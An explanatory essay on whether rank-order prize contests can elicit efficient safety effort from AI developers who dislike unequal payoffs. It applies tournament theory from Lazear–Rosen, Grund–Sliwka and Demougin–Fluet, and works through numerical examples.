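# Can prizes elicit full safety effort from AI developers who dislike unequal payoffs?

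## What would it mean for a prize to elicit full safety effort?

A contest, or rank-order tournament, pays by rank, so whoever does best on some measure takes the larger prize, however narrow the margin. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1980s, mainly to explain promotions and executive pay. They found that, under certain assumptions, a contest with well-chosen prizes leads rivals to put in the efficient amount of effort. In principle, the same scheme could pay AI developers for making their systems safe. But the classic result assumes that contestants care only about their own money, and experiments have found that many people also care how their pay compares with someone else's.

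Two companies that develop AI systems can each put in safety effort, which is costly work that makes their systems less likely to cause harm. Examples in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) include testing systems during development, studying their social effects before release, and being willing to delay a launch or abandon a project that is not safe enough. All of this takes time and money, and a company may never earn the cost back through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

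Much of the benefit lands elsewhere. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person who never agreed to it, the victim bears the harm, and the victim need not be anybody's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a typical market failure, and adds that incentives weaken further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer can fall short even where nobody outside the market gets hurt. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, and finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety because the fees it bargains for do not capture the whole gain. (The model covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice, not catastrophes.)

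Developers have some reasons of their own to be careful, such as reputation, liability, and staff who care what their products do. In the simplest model, which leaves these out, a developer's only return on extra safety effort is what the designer pays for it. The designer may be a government, a foundation or a group of firms. It would like to buy safety effort directly but can see only a measure of performance, which equals effort plus a random error.

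"Full" effort here means first-best effort, the level at which one more unit costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents, rather than all the effort a company could possibly make. Suppose each unit prevents $1 million of expected harm and e units cost a developer $(e²/20) million, so each unit costs more than the last. At 5 units, the next one costs about half a million dollars, so it is well worth adding. At 10 units, the cost of a little more effort reaches $1 million per unit, so first-best effort is 10 units. Each developer then spends $5 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Some risk remains, because reducing it further would cost more than the harm prevented.

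If the designer could observe effort and write it into a contract, they would pay each developer $5 million for 10 units of effort, and both would earn the same. Economists use this full-information case as the benchmark for every other scheme.

### The Lazear–Rosen contest

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked how close a contest can come to that benchmark. In their contest, two players compete for two prizes fixed in advance. Each player's score is their chosen effort plus or minus some luck, and the higher score wins the larger prize. The players have the same costs of effort, choose their efforts before they know the outcome, and do not collude.

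What moves them is the prize spread, the winner's prize minus the loser's prize. A developer that adds a unit of effort raises its chance of winning a little, and a larger spread makes that little bit more valuable. In equilibrium each developer stops where

marginal cost of effort = prize spread × g(0).

Here g(0) is the density at zero of the difference between the two random errors. It is roughly how much one more unit of effort raises a developer's chance of winning when both exert equal effort. If g(0) is 0.05, an extra unit raises that chance from 50% to about 55%. With a spread of $20 million, the extra five percentage points are worth $1 million. That equals the marginal cost of effort at 10 units, so both developers stop there, at the first-best level.

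A noisier measure lowers g(0), because effort then has less effect on who wins. If g(0) fell to 0.025, the designer would need a spread of $40 million to elicit the same 10 units. But Lazear and Rosen point out that if measurement is so precise that luck plays too small a part, the contest may have no equilibrium in which each player settles on one definite level of effort.

In this model, both developers make the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins the larger prize, and the winner is no safer than the loser. The chance of winning still motivates both developers because they choose their effort before the prize is awarded.

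The spread between the two prizes determines effort, but their levels also matter because they affect whether developers enter. Under the participation constraint, entering must leave a developer no worse off than staying out. Suppose staying out is worth zero. Each developer expects to spend $5 million on effort and has an even chance of either prize, so the prizes must average at least $5 million. With a spread of $20 million, the lowest prizes that meet this constraint are $15 million for the winner and minus $5 million for the loser, who has to pay that amount.

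The loser's prize is below zero because a developer that made no effort would still collect it, and would sometimes win by luck. If losing paid as well as staying out, a developer would do better by idling than by working, unless the designer let the developers keep some of the surplus. Lazear and Rosen describe the arrangement as an entrance fee that each player posts and then gambles for. In their setting, firms compete for workers and bid the average prize up to the full value of the work, which with these numbers would mean prizes of $20 million and zero. The spread between the prizes and the effort would both be the same.

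In the version with a designer, the prizes total $10 million, which equals what the two developers spend on safety effort. The designer gets first-best effort for what a direct contract would cost, without seeing the effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion in *Prizes and incentives* for contestants who are risk neutral, who value a gamble at its average payout. Contestants who dislike risk would want compensation for the gamble, and a designer would normally give up some efficiency to make the gamble smaller.

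### Why pay by rank at all?

Lazear and Rosen show that a payment per unit of measured output, or a bonus for beating a fixed standard, also brings risk-neutral workers to the efficient effort if the employer picks the right numbers. Efficient effort alone is therefore not a reason to pay by rank instead of using one of these schemes.

One advantage of ranking is that it needs a less precise measure. A designer who pays per unit must know how much better one developer did than the other, on a scale that can be converted into money, while a designer who runs a contest only has to know which did better. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, illustrates the difference. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.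 Any dollar value for the 0.38 points between the first two would be hard to defend. The order is easier to defend, though not by much. The scores do not certify how safely any model performs, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes seven outside reviewers who graded the companies on 37 indicators, largely from public material. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A designer cannot tell from the ranks alone how much of that change came from effort and how much from noise in the grading.

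Ranking also cancels shocks that hit both developers alike. If this year's safety tests are unusually hard, both scores drop and the order stays the same. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare this to setting an exam of unknown difficulty, where a fixed pass mark may fail everyone but grading by percentile corrects for a hard paper. Green and Stokey's *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (1983) compares contests with contracts that pay each agent only for its own output. The best contest does better when the common shock is large enough, but individual contracts do better when there is no common shock, because a contest then makes an agent's pay depend needlessly on its rival's luck. These results assume risk-averse agents. Risk-neutral developers would not mind the extra noise in either scheme, so cancelling additive shocks is convenient for them but does not improve efficiency.

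The remaining reason is credibility. Suppose the designer promises $10 million for good safety performance, and no court could check what the performance was. After the work is done, the designer can call it disappointing and keep the money. As Grund and Sliwka (2002), in *Envy and Compassion in Tournaments*, note, a contest avoids this, because the designer can commit to paying out both prizes. The total is the same whoever wins, so the designer saves nothing by misreporting the result. (A designer with a favourite could still hand it the larger prize. The commitment protects the purse, not the ranking.)

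This combination is attractive in theory for AI safety, because the measures are crude, the tests keep changing, and much of what a developer does would be hard to prove in court.

### When contestants compare their pay

Everything so far assumes that a developer who gets $15 million feels the same about it whether its rival gets $15 million or has to pay $5 million. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, drop that assumption. They propose a utility function, a formula for how well off someone is all things considered, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in either direction. Grund and Sliwka take the two-person version, apply it to prizes and subtract the cost of effort:

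utility = own prize − α × (amount behind the rival) − β × (amount ahead of the rival) − cost of effort.

Only one of the two middle terms can apply at a time, since a contestant can't be both behind and ahead. Grund and Sliwka call the dislike of being behind envy, measured by α (alpha), and the dislike of being ahead compassion, measured by β (beta). Together they make up inequity aversion. When α and β are both zero, the formula describes the self-interested contestant of Lazear and Rosen.

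A person with a β of 0.5 who is already ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. A person with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible, so they keep β below 1. They put no ceiling on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the payoff of the person ahead by $1.25, and they think some people in bargaining experiments behave like this. They also assume that envy is at least as strong as compassion, because subjects in earlier experiments minded being behind more than being ahead. They exclude negative values of β, which would describe people who enjoy being ahead, though they believe such people exist.

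Now put the function to work on the contest above. The prizes are $15 million and minus $5 million, so the spread is $20 million, and each developer has spent $5 million on effort. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25, values picked for easy arithmetic and not taken from any data. In millions of dollars, the winner's utility is

15 − (0.25 × 20) − 5 = 5,

and the loser's is

−5 − (0.5 × 20) − 5 = −20.

Two self-interested developers in the same contest would have ended up with 10 and −10. The inequality has left the winner worse off by the equivalent of $5 million and the loser by the equivalent of $10 million, in addition to any money each paid or received.

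In this formula, developers compare only their prizes, not their total profits or what each spent on effort, and the designer's own budget does not enter. Fehr and Schmidt built the function for laboratory games between anonymous people who start as equals, where it is natural to suppose that players compare themselves with the others in the room. They say that whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory is an empirical matter. The formula also does not establish whether a company compares itself with anyone in this sense.

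### Two meanings of "endogenous prizes"

The term "endogenous" prizes causes confusion in this literature. Grund and Sliwka use it for prizes that the designer chooses, knowing how the contestants will respond and that they are free to stay out, as distinct from prizes that are given in advance. The designer sets both amounts before the work starts, and nothing the contestants do afterwards changes them.

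Other papers use "endogenous" for prizes whose size depends on the contestants' efforts. Jönsson and Schmutzler (2013), in *All-Pay Auctions*, give the example of a patent race. A firm that does more research is more likely to get the patent and also tends to have a better product, which makes the monopoly profit from the patent larger. A regulator cannot freely choose how that profit grows with effort, because technology and consumer demand largely determine it. Their contests also differ in that the highest effort wins for certain and there is no measurement error. A finding about endogenous prizes in one sense therefore need not hold in the other. The profit from being first to market with a powerful AI system would be endogenous in the patent-race sense, while a safety prize set by a foundation is endogenous in Grund and Sliwka's sense. From here on, "endogenous" has Grund and Sliwka's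 meaning.

Two developers dislike unequal payoffs, with α and β above zero. A designer who cannot see their safety effort chooses both prizes, but must leave each developer willing to enter. In Lazear and Rosen's model, where developers care only about their own money, the designer would choose a prize spread that brings both to first-best effort. The question is whether the designer would still choose a spread that does so when the developers dislike unequal payoffs.

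## Why does a contest fall short when developers dislike inequality?

A contest motivates developers by paying the winner more than the loser, but developers who dislike unequal payoffs lose utility from that difference. Because they are free to stay out, the designer has to compensate them for the loss. Safety effort then costs the designer more than the developers spend on it, so the designer would choose a smaller spread between the prizes and get less than first-best effort.

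Grund and Sliwka proved this in a 2002 working paper. They first showed that if the prizes are already fixed, a dislike of inequality makes developers work harder, provided they mind being behind more than being ahead. They then showed that the contest falls short when the designer sets the prizes and the developers can refuse to enter.

### The set-up

Two identical developers each choose an effort level e, which prevents harm worth h(e). This value rises with effort but may flatten out, as when a second month of testing finds fewer faults than the first. Effort costs the developer C(e), and each further unit costs more than the last. The designer measures h(e) with a random error, and the developer with the higher measurement wins. Both developers have Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, in which α measures envy and β measures compassion.

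Grund and Sliwka assume that α is larger than β, and think it most plausible that their sum is less than 1. If the sum were greater than 1, raising only the winner's prize would make the contest less attractive to enter, because the extra inequality would outweigh the extra money.

Consider again the two-developer contest from the previous section, now with money measured in tens of millions of dollars and effort in blocks of ten units. The formulas become h(e) = e and C(e) = e²/2. First-best effort is now 1, at which each developer spends 0.5 and prevents harm worth 1. The production surplus, which is the total harm prevented minus total spending, is therefore 2 − 1 = 1.

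Each random error is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The difference between two such errors has a triangular density g that runs from −2 to 2 and peaks at zero. The area under the triangle must be 1, so g(0) = 1/2. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.1, and let staying out be worth zero.

### Step one: fixed prizes

Suppose the prizes are already in place and both developers have entered. Compared with losing, winning brings in the whole spread. The winner gives back β of it in compassion, but also escapes the envy it would have felt as the loser, which is worth α of it. In utility, then, the gap between winning and losing is

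(1 + α − β) × spread.

For a selfish developer, the gap in value between winning and losing equals the spread between the prizes. Envy widens this gap by making losing worse, and compassion narrows it by making winning less enjoyable.

Each developer still adds effort until the gain from a better chance of winning equals the marginal cost, C′(e), but a little more effort now raises output by h′(e), the marginal return to effort, instead of one for one. Grund and Sliwka's condition for equilibrium is therefore

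spread × (1 + α − β) × g(0) = C′(e) / h′(e).

Both developers face the same condition, so they choose the same effort. The right-hand side rises with effort because the marginal cost of effort rises and its marginal return falls. A larger left-hand side therefore means more effort. Grund and Sliwka's first proposition is that if α is greater than β, inequity-averse developers work harder than selfish ones for the same prizes.

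In the example, the spread of 2 that brings selfish developers to first-best effort draws effort of 2 × 1.2 × 1/2 = 1.2 from the inequity-averse pair. This exceeds the efficient level, because the last bit of effort costs 1.2 per unit but is worth only 1.

Developers who dislike unequal outcomes compete harder in a contest because slacking doesn't make the outcome more equal. One developer wins and the other loses whatever they do, and the gap between the two prizes is fixed. Each developer can change only its chance of ending up behind, which it minds more than ending up ahead.

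The result depends on envy being stronger than compassion. If compassion were stronger, fixed prizes would draw less effort from inequity-averse developers than from selfish ones. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to data. The mean estimate was 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for compassion, so envy is stronger on average, though by less than in the example.

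Grund and Sliwka also let the two rivals differ in their preferences. The more envious rival works harder if both are equally compassionate, and the more compassionate one works less if both are equally envious. If only one developer in the example is inequity averse and the spread is 2, it chooses an effort of about 1.09 and its selfish rival about 0.91, so the inequity-averse developer wins roughly 59% of the time. It has no advantage in skill or costs, but it works harder because it has more to lose from coming second.

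With fixed prizes, the designer earns more from inequity-averse developers than from selfish ones. It pays out the same total however hard they work, so its profit rises with envy and falls with compassion. Grund and Sliwka call this a straightforward corollary of their first proposition. For example, the prizes that were right for selfish developers were 1.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser, a total payout of 1. With these prizes, the designer would get 2 units of prevented harm from selfish developers and keep 1, while it gets 2.4 from the inequity-averse pair and keeps 1.4.

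The developers fare much worse. Each spends 0.72 on effort. The winner ends up with

1.5 − (0.1 × 2) − 0.72 = 0.58,

and the loser with

−0.5 − (0.3 × 2) − 0.72 = −1.82.

If each outcome is equally likely, entering is worth −0.62 and staying out is worth zero, so neither developer would enter. The corollary applies only where something else guarantees participation, such as prizes that were generous from the start.

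### Step two: the designer chooses the prizes

Now the designer can set both prizes, and each developer compares the contest with an outside option worth U₀. Half the time the developer wins and gains (1 − β) times the spread on top of the loser's prize. The other half it loses and suffers α times the spread. It enters if

loser's prize + ½ × (1 − α − β) × spread − C(e) ≥ U₀.

The designer has no reason to leave anything over. If it takes the same amount off both prizes, the spread stays the same, and so does effort, but the designer saves money. It can go on doing this until the developers are only just willing to enter. At that point the two sides are equal, and the two prizes add up to

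2U₀ + 2C(e) + (α + β) × spread.

The first two terms are what the designer would pay under a direct contract for effort, and the last is the inequity cost. The loser suffers α times the spread and the winner suffers β times the spread, so the total is the same whoever wins. The designer adds the compensation to both prizes, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

The designer therefore chooses the spread that maximises

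2h(e) − 2C(e) − (α + β) × spread − 2U₀,

knowing that the spread determines e through the condition in step one. With selfish developers the third term is zero, and the designer simply maximises the production surplus. That is why, in Lazear and Rosen's model, a designer is happy to pay for first-best effort. With inequity-averse developers, every increase in the spread raises effort but also raises the compensation.

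The table shows what this does to the example. In each row the prizes are the lowest that persuade both developers to enter.

| | Spread | Effort of each | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Production surplus | Inequity cost | Designer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish developers, first-best effort | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inequity-averse, same spread | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
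| Inequity-averse, first-best effort | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Inequity-averse, designer's best choice | 1.11 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Keeping the old spread of 2 is a poor choice once the developers must be willing to enter. The designer has to raise each prize by 0.62, which uses up most of the 1.4 it seemed to keep. Reducing the spread to 1.67 brings effort back to exactly 1, because 1.67 × 1.2 × 1/2 = 1. The inequity cost is then 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67, which leaves the designer with a third of the production surplus.

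The designer can do better by asking for less effort. If it reduces effort from 1 to 0.9, the production surplus falls only from 1 to 0.99, because the last units of effort cost almost as much as they are worth. The smaller prize spread saves about 0.07 in compensation. Each further reduction of the same size loses a little more surplus than the one before but saves the same amount of compensation, and the two balance at an effort of 0.67. Each developer then makes 6.7 units of safety effort instead of 10, and the designer keeps $4.4 million instead of $3.3 million.

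This reasoning does not depend on the particular numbers. Near first-best effort, the production surplus is almost flat, so a small reduction in effort barely lowers it, while the inequity cost falls in proportion to the reduction. The designer therefore gains by eliciting less than first-best effort whenever α + β is above zero, however small.

The general proof replaces the spread with the amount that step one requires for a given effort:

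spread = C′(e) / [h′(e) × (1 + α − β) × g(0)].

The designer's problem then has only one unknown, e. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by two gives the condition for second-best effort:

h′(e) − [(α + β) / (2 × (1 + α − β) × g(0))] × [C″(e)h′(e) − C′(e)h″(e)] / h′(e)² = C′(e).

Here C″(e) is how quickly the marginal cost rises, and h″(e) is how quickly the marginal return changes. Without the middle term, this would be the first-best condition, h′(e) = C′(e). The middle term is the extra inequity cost, per developer, of inducing one more unit of effort from both. It is positive because C″ is positive and h″ is zero or negative. So h′(e) is still greater than C′(e) at the effort the designer chooses, and another unit of safety effort would prevent more harm than it costs the developer. Since C′ rises with effort and h′ does not, the chosen effort is below the first-best level. This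 is Grund and Sliwka's second proposition.

With the example's numbers, the second bracket and its denominator come to 1, and the first bracket comes to 0.4/1.2, or one third. The condition becomes 1 − 1/3 = e, which gives the 0.67 in the table. Grund and Sliwka state more flatly in the abstract of the 2005 journal version that first-best efforts “cannot be implemented when prizes are endogenous.”

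### Why envy's extra motivation doesn't help

Grund and Sliwka draw a second corollary from this, which reverses the first. A designer who can set the prizes earns more from selfish developers than from inequity-averse ones. In the example, the designer keeps 1 from the selfish pair and 0.44 from the inequity-averse pair. Lower effort accounts for 0.11 of the 0.56 difference. The remaining 0.44 goes to the developers as compensation, which leaves them no better off than if they had stayed out.

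Envy makes developers work harder for a given spread between the prizes, so a spread of 1.67 instead of 2 is enough for an effort of 1. But the smaller spread doesn't save the designer money, because selfish developers care only about the average prize. A designer facing them can widen the spread at no extra cost by moving money from the loser's prize to the winner's.

The loss from inequality is different, because the only way to remove it by changing the two prizes is to make them equal, and then nobody would make an effort.

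Grund and Sliwka say that the incentive effect “vanishes entirely” once the designer can adapt the prizes. This is slightly too strong, since 1 + α − β is still there in the second-best condition, in the denominator. Envy reduces the spread that a given effort requires, and so reduces the inequity cost somewhat. If it didn't, an effort of 1 would still need a spread of 2, and the inequity cost would be 0.8 instead of 0.67. But envy can't pay for itself this way. For a given effort, the inequity cost is proportional to

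(α + β) / (1 + α − β),

and under Grund and Sliwka's assumptions this always rises when α rises.

Compassion reduces the designer's preferred effort more than envy does, because it weakens the incentive as well as adding to the inequity cost. In the example, raising envy (α) from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the preferred effort from 0.67 to 0.62, while raising compassion (β) from 0.1 to 0.2 instead lowers it to 0.55. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to recruit developers who feel for their rivals, since they are the most expensive to motivate in a contest.

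Demougin and Fluet (2003) developed a similar model at the same time in *Inequity Aversion in Tournament*. They call the inequity cost an inequality premium, by analogy with the premium that risk-averse people would pay to avoid a gamble. A developer with these preferences behaves somewhat like a risk-averse one, since falling behind hurts it more than pulling ahead by the same amount pleases it. But in their model, someone whose own payoff is certain still loses utility when a rival gambles, because the rival will end up either ahead or behind. Ordinary risk aversion would not cause this loss.

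Demougin and Fluet also test one of the less natural assumptions in Grund and Sliwka's model, that developers compare only their prizes. In Demougin and Fluet's model, developers compare their prizes minus the cost of their effort. A developer that works harder and still loses is then even further behind, which makes it more reluctant to work hard. If it wins, the extra cost narrows its lead, so a compassionate winner minds the cost less. When envy exceeds compassion, the first effect is stronger, so a given prize spread still draws more effort from inequity-averse developers than from selfish ones, but by a smaller margin.

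With the example's α and β, an effort of 1 requires a spread of 1.83 under Demougin and Fluet's formula, compared with 1.67 under Grund and Sliwka's. The designer's best choice is then an effort of 0.63, of which it keeps 0.40. Measuring inequality after the cost of effort therefore makes the shortfall slightly worse. In both papers, more envy raises the designer's costs as long as the designer can charge the loser where necessary.

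### How large is the shortfall?

The two propositions show that effort falls short, but the size of the shortfall depends on how well the designer can measure performance and how much the developers dislike inequality.

The designer can make up for a noisier measure with a wider prize spread, which costs nothing extra when developers are selfish and risk-neutral but costs money when they are inequity-averse. If the random errors in the example double in size, so that they run from −2 to 2, g(0) falls to 1/4. The designer keeps the spread at 1.11, but effort is now only 0.33 and the designer is left with 0.11. If the errors run from −½ to ½ instead, effort rises to 0.83 and the designer is left with 0.69.

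A designer would therefore pay for a better measure, even though it never needed one for selfish developers. Demougin and Fluet's model lets the designer spend money to make the ranking more accurate. When the designer isn't constrained by a limit on how much it can charge the loser, stronger envy or compassion leads it to buy more accuracy, because a more accurate ranking allows a smaller spread. But the designer can't make the ranking perfectly accurate, because the contest still needs some luck.

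An α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1 represent a mild dislike of inequality. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages are higher, at 0.467 and 0.331, but they come from people, not companies, so they are only a rough guide to what a strong dislike would do here. With those averages and the original errors, the designer does best by inducing an effort of about 0.30, and keeps only 0.09. Inducing first-best effort would mean an inequity cost of about 1.4. That exceeds the entire production surplus of 1, so a designer who insisted on first-best effort would do better to hold no contest.

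## Is first-best effort impossible, or only too expensive?

Prizes can bring inequity-averse developers to first-best effort. In the example, a prize spread of 1.67 does so for both developers. Grund and Sliwka write in the body of the 2002 paper that the designer can induce any effort she likes, but that first-best effort is "too costly". In the abstract of the journal version, they write that first-best efforts "cannot be implemented", which sounds as if no pair of prizes could bring developers to that level. That is a stronger claim than they prove.

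Prizes can induce first-best effort, but doing so isn't the designer's best choice. A designer might still pay for it, and other assumptions could change what it costs or who pays. The calculations below test those assumptions on the same two developers, since neither Grund and Sliwka nor Demougin and Fluet give a numerical example. Unless stated otherwise, α is 0.3, β is 0.1, staying out is worth zero, and money is in tens of millions of dollars.

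### When safety is worth more

So far, a block of ten units of effort has prevented $10 million of expected harm, which counts as 1. Suppose it is worth v instead, while the designer still measures effort with the same random error. First-best effort is then v, because the marginal cost of effort in the example equals e. The inequity cost of any given effort stays the same, since the spread needed to draw that effort doesn't depend on what the public gains from it. The designer's best choice is therefore

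second-best effort = v − 0.33.

The gap is always 3.3 units of effort, so it matters less as safety becomes more valuable. The shortfall is 33% of first-best effort when v is 1, and 17% when v is 2. A designer who insists on first-best effort gives up the same $1.1 million in both cases. When v is 1, that is a quarter of what it could have kept, and when v is 2 it is only 4%. (If v is below 0.33, the contest isn't worth holding.)

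A designer who expects safety effort to prevent very large harms would therefore choose nearly first-best effort anyway, and getting the rest of the way would cost little more. But the contest has a different problem when v is high.

To draw an effort of 2 from each developer, the designer has to make winning worth 4 more than losing, in utility. Each developer has an even chance of winning, so competing gains it 2 on average over certain defeat, but the effort lowers its utility by 2. A developer that idles against a rival working this hard is certain to lose, because luck can't make up a gap of 2, but it avoids the effort and so does equally well. If the designer tries to induce even more effort, idling becomes better than matching the rival. But if one developer idles, the other no longer needs to work so hard, and then the first does better by competing again. With neither settling on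 a definite level of effort, the contest no longer has the pure-strategy equilibrium that the formulas depend on.

In the example, no spread induces first-best effort in this way once v exceeds 2. Here "cannot be implemented" would be literally true, but envy would not be the reason, because selfish developers reach the same limit at the same effort. Grund and Sliwka note that an equilibrium exists if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

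The designer could raise the limit on inducible effort from 2 to 4 by doubling the random errors in the measure. This costs nothing with selfish developers, but with the inequity-averse pair it doubles the inequity cost of any given effort and increases the shortfall from 3.3 units to 6.7.

### Compulsory entry

Because developers can refuse to enter, the designer compensates them for inequality. A government might remove that choice, for instance by making participation a condition of selling AI systems. If it set the average prize equal to the cost of effort and added nothing for inequality, it would pay the same as under a direct contract and would therefore choose first-best effort. The spread would be 1.67, with prizes of 1.33 for the winner and −0.33 for the loser.

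The inequity cost is still 0.67 in total, but now the developers bear it themselves. Each can expect to end up 0.33 worse off than without the contest, the equivalent of $3.3 million. Compulsion gets the government more safety effort by moving this loss from its budget to the developers.

If the designer wants to keep as much money as possible, a levy on developers that stay out would let it pay smaller prizes but wouldn't change the effort it chooses. With a levy of 0.2, the designer can cut both prizes by 0.2 without losing anyone, but it still chooses an effort of 0.67. Even with the levy, a wider gap between the prizes raises effort but makes the contest less attractive, so the designer would have to give back part of the cut to keep the developers in.

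For the same reason, the power to compel entry restores first-best effort only if the government doesn't use it to take as much money from developers as they will bear. This result also assumes that developers can't escape. A developer that can leave the country or stop selling AI systems still has an outside option, even if it is a bad one.

### If the loser can't be charged

The designer's preferred contest in the example has a loser's prize of −0.11, so the losing developer pays $1.1 million. A foundation would probably struggle to collect this. Under limited liability, the lowest possible prize is zero.

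Suppose the designer keeps the spread at 1.11 but raises the loser's prize to zero. Effort stays at 0.67, and each developer now expects to be 0.11 better off than if it had stayed out, a surplus economists call a rent. The designer can't recover the rent by charging the loser, but it can reduce it by raising the spread to draw more effort. Each additional block of effort from both developers adds 1.67 to the winner's prize and prevents harm worth 2, so the designer keeps raising the spread until the rent is gone, at an effort of exactly 1. Beyond that point it would also have to raise the loser's prize, and more effort would no longer be worth the cost.

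The designer reaches first-best effort without aiming for it, only because these parameters happen to produce it. The table shows this by varying envy while keeping β at 0.1. First-best effort is 1 in every row.

| Envy (α) | Effort if the loser can be charged | Designer keeps | Effort if the loser can't be charged | Designer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
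| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

With an α of 0.2, limited liability leads to too much effort. The developers have a larger rent, and the designer makes them work it off by raising effort past the point where the last unit of effort prevents as much harm as it costs. With an α of 0.4, it leads to too little effort, and at 0.5 it makes no difference because the designer wouldn't want to charge the loser anyway.

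The result also depends on the value of staying out and the size of the random errors. If staying out is worth $1.1 million or more to each developer, the designer no longer wants a negative prize for the loser, and effort returns to 0.67. If the random errors are twice as large, a block of effort from both developers adds 3.33 to the winner's prize but prevents harm worth only 2. The designer then does best to hold no contest, whereas a designer who could charge the loser would still induce an effort of 0.33.

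When the designer can't charge the loser, it also earns less from selfish developers than from the inequity-averse pair. Getting first-best effort from selfish developers takes prizes of 2 and 0. These add up to the full value of the harm prevented, so the designer keeps nothing, compared with 0.33 from the inequity-averse pair. This reverses Grund and Sliwka's second corollary, that a designer who sets the prizes earns more from selfish developers.

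### When does a designer gain from envy?

Demougin and Fluet build limited liability into their contest from the start. They ask how much the designer must pay for a given level of effort, rather than which level it would choose. Because their contestants compare prizes net of effort costs, the spread needed for an effort of e is

spread = λ × C′(e) / g(0), where λ = [1 + ½(α − β)] / (1 + α − β).

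The average payment to each developer is the larger of two amounts:

- λ × C′(e) / (2g(0)), if the loser's prize is zero and the developers earn a rent;
- U₀ + C(e) + (α + β) × λ × C′(e) / (2g(0)), if they earn no rent.

More envy lowers λ because a smaller spread provides the same motivation. When developers earn a rent, the designer pays only the winner's prize, so a smaller spread saves money. When they earn no rent, the designer has to compensate them for inequality, and the last term in the second amount rises with envy. More compassion raises the cost in both cases.

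If the example's other numbers stay the same, first-best effort costs about $9.5 million per developer when α is 0.2 and $9.2 million when α is 0.3. At 0.4, the rent is gone and the cost rises to $9.4 million. So a designer who can't charge the loser may prefer developers who are moderately envious.

Whether envy helps the designer also depends on how much a more accurate ranking costs. If accuracy is expensive, the designer accepts a noisy ranking and a wide gap between prizes, and the developers earn a rent. More envy then helps the designer by reducing the winner's prize and letting the designer spend less on measurement. If accuracy is cheap, the designer buys enough of it to remove the rent, and more envy raises the designer's total cost.

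Between these cases, the designer buys just enough accuracy to leave developers no rent while keeping the loser's prize at zero. Greater envy then raises the average payment but lets the designer use a cruder ranking. If accuracy is expensive enough at that point, the designer saves more on measurement than it spends on extra pay. A designer who finds safety performance hard to measure may therefore gain from developers' envy, which would raise its costs if measurement were easy.

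### Spite and unequal envy

The shortfall also depends on the assumption that a winner dislikes being ahead, or at least doesn't enjoy it much. Grund and Sliwka drop this assumption by letting β be negative, which makes the developers spiteful. As long as spite is weaker than envy, the designer still induces less than first-best effort. If the two are equally strong, the winner's pleasure cancels the loser's pain and the designer chooses first-best effort. With an α of 0.3 and a β of −0.3, for example, the designer needs a spread of only 1.25 to induce an effort of 1 and has no net inequity cost to compensate.

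If spite is stronger than envy, the designer induces too much effort. With a β of −0.5, its best choice is an effort of 1.11, which costs each developer about $6.2 million. The prizes average only $4.9 million, so the developers lose money on average, but they enter anyway because the prospect of beating each other makes up for the loss. Grund and Sliwka note that the designer exploits this only to a limited extent, because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last while the gain from spite grows at a constant rate.

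When two developers are unequally envious, a larger budget can't bring both to first-best effort. If one has the example's preferences and the other is selfish, their efforts are always in the ratio of 1.2 to 1, but first-best effort is 1 for both because they have the same costs and prevent the same harm. A single pair of prizes can bring one of them to 1, but never both. In this case the journal abstract's wording is correct even for a designer with an unlimited budget. The designer could try to offer each developer different prizes, but would need to know how envious each one was.

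Grund and Sliwka also consider contestants who can improve their chances by sabotaging each other. The utility gap that makes envious contestants work harder also makes them commit more sabotage. A designer who reduces the prize spread to discourage sabotage also gets less productive effort, even when contestants are selfish.

### Does envy count as a social cost?

All these calculations treat the inequity cost as a loss to either the designer or the developers. Whether a government should count it as a loss to society is an ethical question, and the answer changes what "first best" means.

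If envy counts as a harm, the best outcome is an effort of 1 with equal pay, as under a direct contract. A contest can match that effort only by creating inequality, which is harmful. The best a contest can do for everyone taken together is an effort of 0.67, which is what the designer chooses, so a government would make matters worse by demanding more. If envy doesn't count, how the prizes are divided doesn't matter and an effort of 1 is better, so the designer's choice of 0.67 wastes $1.1 million of production surplus.

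Economists usually judge policies by how well off people are in their own view, an approach called welfarism. Envy then works somewhat like pollution, because when one person's gain makes another unhappy, society gains less than the first person does. Weinzierl (2016), in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*, notes that this leads standard tax theory to recommend more redistribution.

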